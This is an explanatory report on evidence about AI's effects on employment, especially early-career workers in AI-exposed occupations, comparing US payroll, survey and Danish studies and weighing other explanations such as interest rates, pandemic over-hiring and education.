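The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. The paper uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

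| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, it would also have grown by 10 per cent. It is therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been:

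0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent. Employers reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, whereas widespread dismissals would have made them more likely to leave. This drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare jobs within the same firm. This removes the effect of firm-wide changes, such as a drop in sales that reduces hiring of young accountants and young warehouse staff alike. Earlier versions of the study led with this estimate, a decline of 13 per cent with data to July 2025 and 16 per cent with data to September 2025. The latest within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but their precision varies from sample to sample. They were also sensitive to improvements in how the researchers match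 job titles to occupations. The 19 per cent figure comes from the simpler comparison, which does not adjust for conditions at each firm.

### A relative fall and an absolute loss

A 19 per cent shortfall does not mean that 19 per cent of jobs have been lost. Each row of the table describes an imaginary economy that started with 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs.

| | Exposed jobs now | Other jobs now | Shortfall in exposed jobs | Change in all jobs |
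|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs shrink, others grow | 890 | 1,100 | 19% | −10 |
| Both grow | 1,050 | 1,300 | 19% | +350 |
| Exposed jobs shrink, others stay the same | 810 | 1,000 | 19% | −190 |

The first row uses the growth rates from the payroll study. In the actual sample, exposed jobs made up 57 per cent of young people's employment at the start, so the total fell by about 2 per cent:

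(0.57 × −11) + (0.43 × 10) = −2.0

The shortfall also exaggerates the loss when people move from exposed jobs to other jobs. If 100 young workers in the imaginary economy made that move, exposed employment would fall to 900 and other employment would rise to 1,100. The shortfall would be 18 per cent even though nobody was out of work, because each move lowers one figure and raises the other.

Young people are also a small part of the workforce. They held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study's main results every month. An 11 per cent fall in their jobs exposed to AI is only about 0.5 per cent of all jobs in the sample, so total employment could keep growing.

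### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for disruption across the whole US labour market. Its dissimilarity index adds up how much each occupation's share of employment has changed, whether up or down, and divides the total by two. If programmers fell from 10 to 8 per cent of workers, nurses rose from 5 to 7 per cent and no other share changed, the index would be 2 per cent, meaning that 2 per cent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

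Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the Yale Budget Lab's first results, which showed a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the difference was small and began before AI was widely used. The Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

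The index would detect mass automation, but it could easily miss the change in the payroll data. If other occupations gained all the jobs that young people lost in exposed ones, the index would rise by only about half a percentage point in three and a half years. If older people filled those jobs instead, it wouldn't move.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Exposure scores cannot show whether a particular employer uses AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly, surveying about 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, teaching and office administration. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

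Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9 per cent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent if it did not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT was released. Afterwards, their pay and hours changed no differently from non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This was also true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

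Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark too. The 43 per cent of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, however, did not reduce their share of early-career workers more than the rest. At most, the difference was a third of a percentage point. Even if all the encouraging workplaces had cut the share by that much, they would account for less than a quarter of the national decline of about 0.6 points:

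0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14

This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy chatbots and then hire fewer juniors, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect. About 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison workplaces were also exposed to AI. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, even if it has not adopted any.

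Humlum and Vestergaard consider such spillovers small, partly because 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But everyone they surveyed had a job when sampled, so the answers provide little evidence about people employers decided not to hire.

### Why the results differ

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with either earlier summers or other workers.

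| Study | People covered | Latest data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time staff of ADP's clients | June 2026 | People of the same age in less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25 |
| Budget Lab at Yale | All US workers | October 2026 update | Earlier periods | No clear effect |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 11 exposed occupations in Denmark | December 2024 | Workers and workplaces that had not adopted chatbots | No average effect above 2% |
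| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates | August 2026 | Older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |

All four results could be correct. The Danish data end 18 months before the payroll data, and AI improved a great deal in that time. Unemployment can stay flat while hiring falls if graduates take other jobs. Unemployment is also hard to link to exposure, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last occupation, which graduates who have never worked don't have. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* includes Eckhardt and Goldschlag's finding that unemployment rose less in the more exposed occupations, which this classification may help explain. They used the government's monthly household survey, whose sample is too small to show much about one age group in one set of jobs.

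However, the payroll data conflict with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. At ADP's clients, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew only 2 points less. The survey's margin of error runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so sampling error in the survey is unlikely to explain the gap.

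Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that the payroll and survey data disagree in some sectors. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources give similar gaps, at 23 and 21 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs grew 7 points less than less exposed ones in the payroll data but 25 points more in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of this difference. Young people may also have found similar work at employers outside the payroll sample, which includes few firms with fewer than ten staff. The 19 per cent shortfall therefore applies to ADP's clients, and the national figure could be much smaller.

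### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. If higher rates hurt employment most in the occupations exposed to AI, they could explain the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using firms with records back to 2018. Up to June 2026, young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap was 17.8 points.

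The adjustment is imperfect because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries. But the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, which is hard to attribute to borrowing costs.

Employers also hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. Overhiring does not explain the other 17 points. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

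Education is a stronger alternative explanation, because exposed jobs employ more graduates and the pandemic disrupted young people's schooling. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, with a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. But adjusting for education may remove some of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The pattern also appears in occupations with few graduates, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

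The evidence on remote work is mixed. Adjusting for remote work alone leaves a gap of about 15 points in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much more when they used online professional profiles and job advertisements. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

The best evidence that AI contributed to the decline is that the decline depends on how people use AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in the share of an occupation's AI use that automates tasks. The link is weaker for older workers, and there is no similar decline where people use AI to augment their work. However, the tasks that people hand over to Claude may be the same routine tasks that employers were already automating in other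 ways or moving abroad.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier falls probably had other causes. AI may well have caused part of the decline since then, but the payroll data can't show how much.

### Higher productivity with fewer juniors

A fall in junior hiring can raise output per hour even if no individual worker becomes more productive. Suppose a firm has ten senior staff who each produce £60 of output an hour and ten juniors who each produce £30, all working the same hours. If four juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, average output per hour rises from £45 to £48.75.

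| | Before | Juniors find no other work | Juniors find work producing £20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Total output in an hour | £900 | £780 | £860 |
| Output per hour worked | £45.00 | £48.75 | £43.00 |

Output per hour within the firm rises by 8 per cent in either case, because the remaining staff are more senior on average. Across everyone in the example, output per hour rises if the four juniors are out of work and falls if they take less productive jobs. An economist looking only at the firm might credit AI with the gain, even if the firm had cut hiring because of weak sales.

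Statisticians can correct for this by weighting hours by pay. If seniors earn £40 an hour and juniors £20, the firm's weighted labour falls by 13 per cent, the same as its output, so productivity does not change. Simple output per hour lacks this correction. The distortion is probably small for the United States. If the young people missing from exposed jobs amounted to 0.5 per cent of all workers and would have been half as productive as average, their absence would raise output per hour by about 0.25 per cent over three and a half years.

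Average pay has the same problem. In the example, it rises from £30 to £32.50 an hour although nobody gets a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new recruits. Base pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, and young recruits' starting pay was not obviously related to exposure. These figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

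### Job quality and autonomy

Payroll records do not show whether a job has become more interesting, more tedious or more closely supervised. In Denmark, chatbots changed people's work well before they changed pay. About 17 per cent of users whose employers had a policy to promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 8 per cent of users whose employers had no such policy.

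Humlum and Vestergaard classify 35 per cent of these new AI-related tasks as checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. A lawyer may enjoy writing a policy on AI, but a teacher may not enjoy looking for chatbot-written essays. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it.

Most Danish users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks, unlike the Korean workers, who seem to have rested. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots reported higher job satisfaction than other users. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some people may accept unchanged pay because their work has become easier or more engaging, a gain that would not appear in wages or GDP.

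Evidence on autonomy is scarcer. Encouragement to use AI can become a requirement, as at the software company Shopify, which now treats AI use as a baseline expectation of its staff. A worker who chooses when to use a chatbot has more control than one who must use it and then answer for its mistakes, but both would answer yes to a survey that asks only whether they use AI. Job counts don't measure this difference either, just as staff numbers in Japanese nursing homes did not show how hard a night shift was.

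### Starting a career

Employment rates do not show the loss when a graduate who hoped to become a programmer works in a shop instead. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, measures this kind of loss by comparing graduates by degree subject. Among those with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu found a flat unemployment rate, which is compatible with these results because their rate is an average across all recent graduates and does not count those in worse jobs as unemployed. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one, the rate was nearly 2 percentage points higher but still showed no significant rise in 2026.

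AI may make it easier for some people to enter a new occupation. Danish chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially to IT support. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But most of the others had not changed occupation, and people often move because they have found a better-paid job, so a large part of the difference may be unrelated to chatbots.

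The loss of entry-level jobs has affected young women more than young men. In the ADP sample, 44 per cent of early-career women worked in the most exposed fifth of occupations in November 2022, compared with 32 per cent of men. Employment in those occupations has since fallen by 4.5 per cent a year for young women and 2.5 per cent a year for young men. Women have also done worse than men in the least exposed jobs, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes most of the AI-related difference to women being more likely to work in exposed occupations. In *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) also finds that men's employment grew faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, largely because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

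Employers that hire fewer young workers may also have fewer experienced staff years later. In the payroll data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and from colleagues. Many people acquire it in junior jobs. If the insurer hires six graduates a year instead of ten for five years, it will have trained 20 fewer people. Meanwhile, its senior staff spend less time teaching and more time handling claims, so its output per hour rises. The national accounts record that rise but not the lost training.
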